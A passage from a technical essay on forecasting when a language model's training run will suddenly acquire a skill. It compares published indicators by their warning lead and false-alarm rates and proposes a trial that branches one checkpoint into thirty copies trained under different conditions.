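The third condition can conflict with the fourth. In experiments on handwritten digits, Howe built a forecaster that gave a median warning of 10,400 steps with few false alarms. It failed when other interventions changed the weight norm, because the features that kept false alarms down depended on the norm.

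| Indicator | Past data only | Threshold set beforehand | Changes in training | False alarms | Gain over simple baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert pathways (Li and colleagues) | No, needs the final loss | None proposed | Untested | Unknown | Better than loss; elapsed steps untested |
| Log-alignment ratio (Shehper and Vaswani) | Yes for its slope; the difference needs a second run | None proposed | Slope differs between optimizers | Unknown | No lead over validation loss shown |
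| Heavy-tail exponent (Prakash and Martin) | Yes | Yes, at 2 | Changes in the opposite direction on modular addition | Unknown | Needs no test data, but falls below 2 after the collapse |
| Previous-token head with early copying (Howe) | Yes | Yes | Relative timing held at new learning rates | 0 of 33 blocked runs | Much longer lead than training loss |

Howe's indicator comes closest, but it covers one skill in small models and requires knowing beforehand which component that skill depends on. It gave no false alarms in 33 runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9%. Halving the batch size made the gap between the head forming and induction appearing 2.35 times as long, so a warning that gave a fixed number of steps would have been badly wrong.

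### A trial that branches one run

A developer with a single run can create something like seeds by copying it. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters reaches a checkpoint at which it still lacks some skill. The developer saves the weights, the optimizer's state and the position in the data, and fixes the indicator's rule. Thirty copies then continue from that point:

- Ten see the same upcoming data in different orders.
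- Ten train without the texts they would need to learn the skill.
- Ten train on the original data with half the learning rate.

The first group tests whether the indicator can predict which copy will acquire the skill earliest. All the copies have the same reading at the branch, so the comparison has to use a landmark analysis of later readings.

The ten copies in the second group give a rough false-alarm rate. Even if none of them produces a false alarm, the true rate could still be 26%. The third group tests whether the indicator and the skill share a driver. If the indicator responds as soon as the learning rate changes, but the skill still appears at the same time, the indicator is probably tracking the schedule.

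If each copy trains for 2% of the full run, the trial takes 60% as much compute as the run itself. That is feasible for a small model but not for the largest ones. The copies also share their early training, so the trial would have to be repeated with copies from another run before anyone relied on its results for other runs.

Wen and colleagues have done a small version of this with three copies of an OLMo3-32B checkpoint. The first continued training on random pretraining data, and its accuracy on the sums kept swinging. The second trained on data chosen to encourage copying the pattern, and the third on data chosen to encourage doing the sums. Each of these two settled into the behaviour its data encouraged. Any indicator would have had the same value in all three copies at the start, so it could not have predicted which would generalize without information about the later training data.
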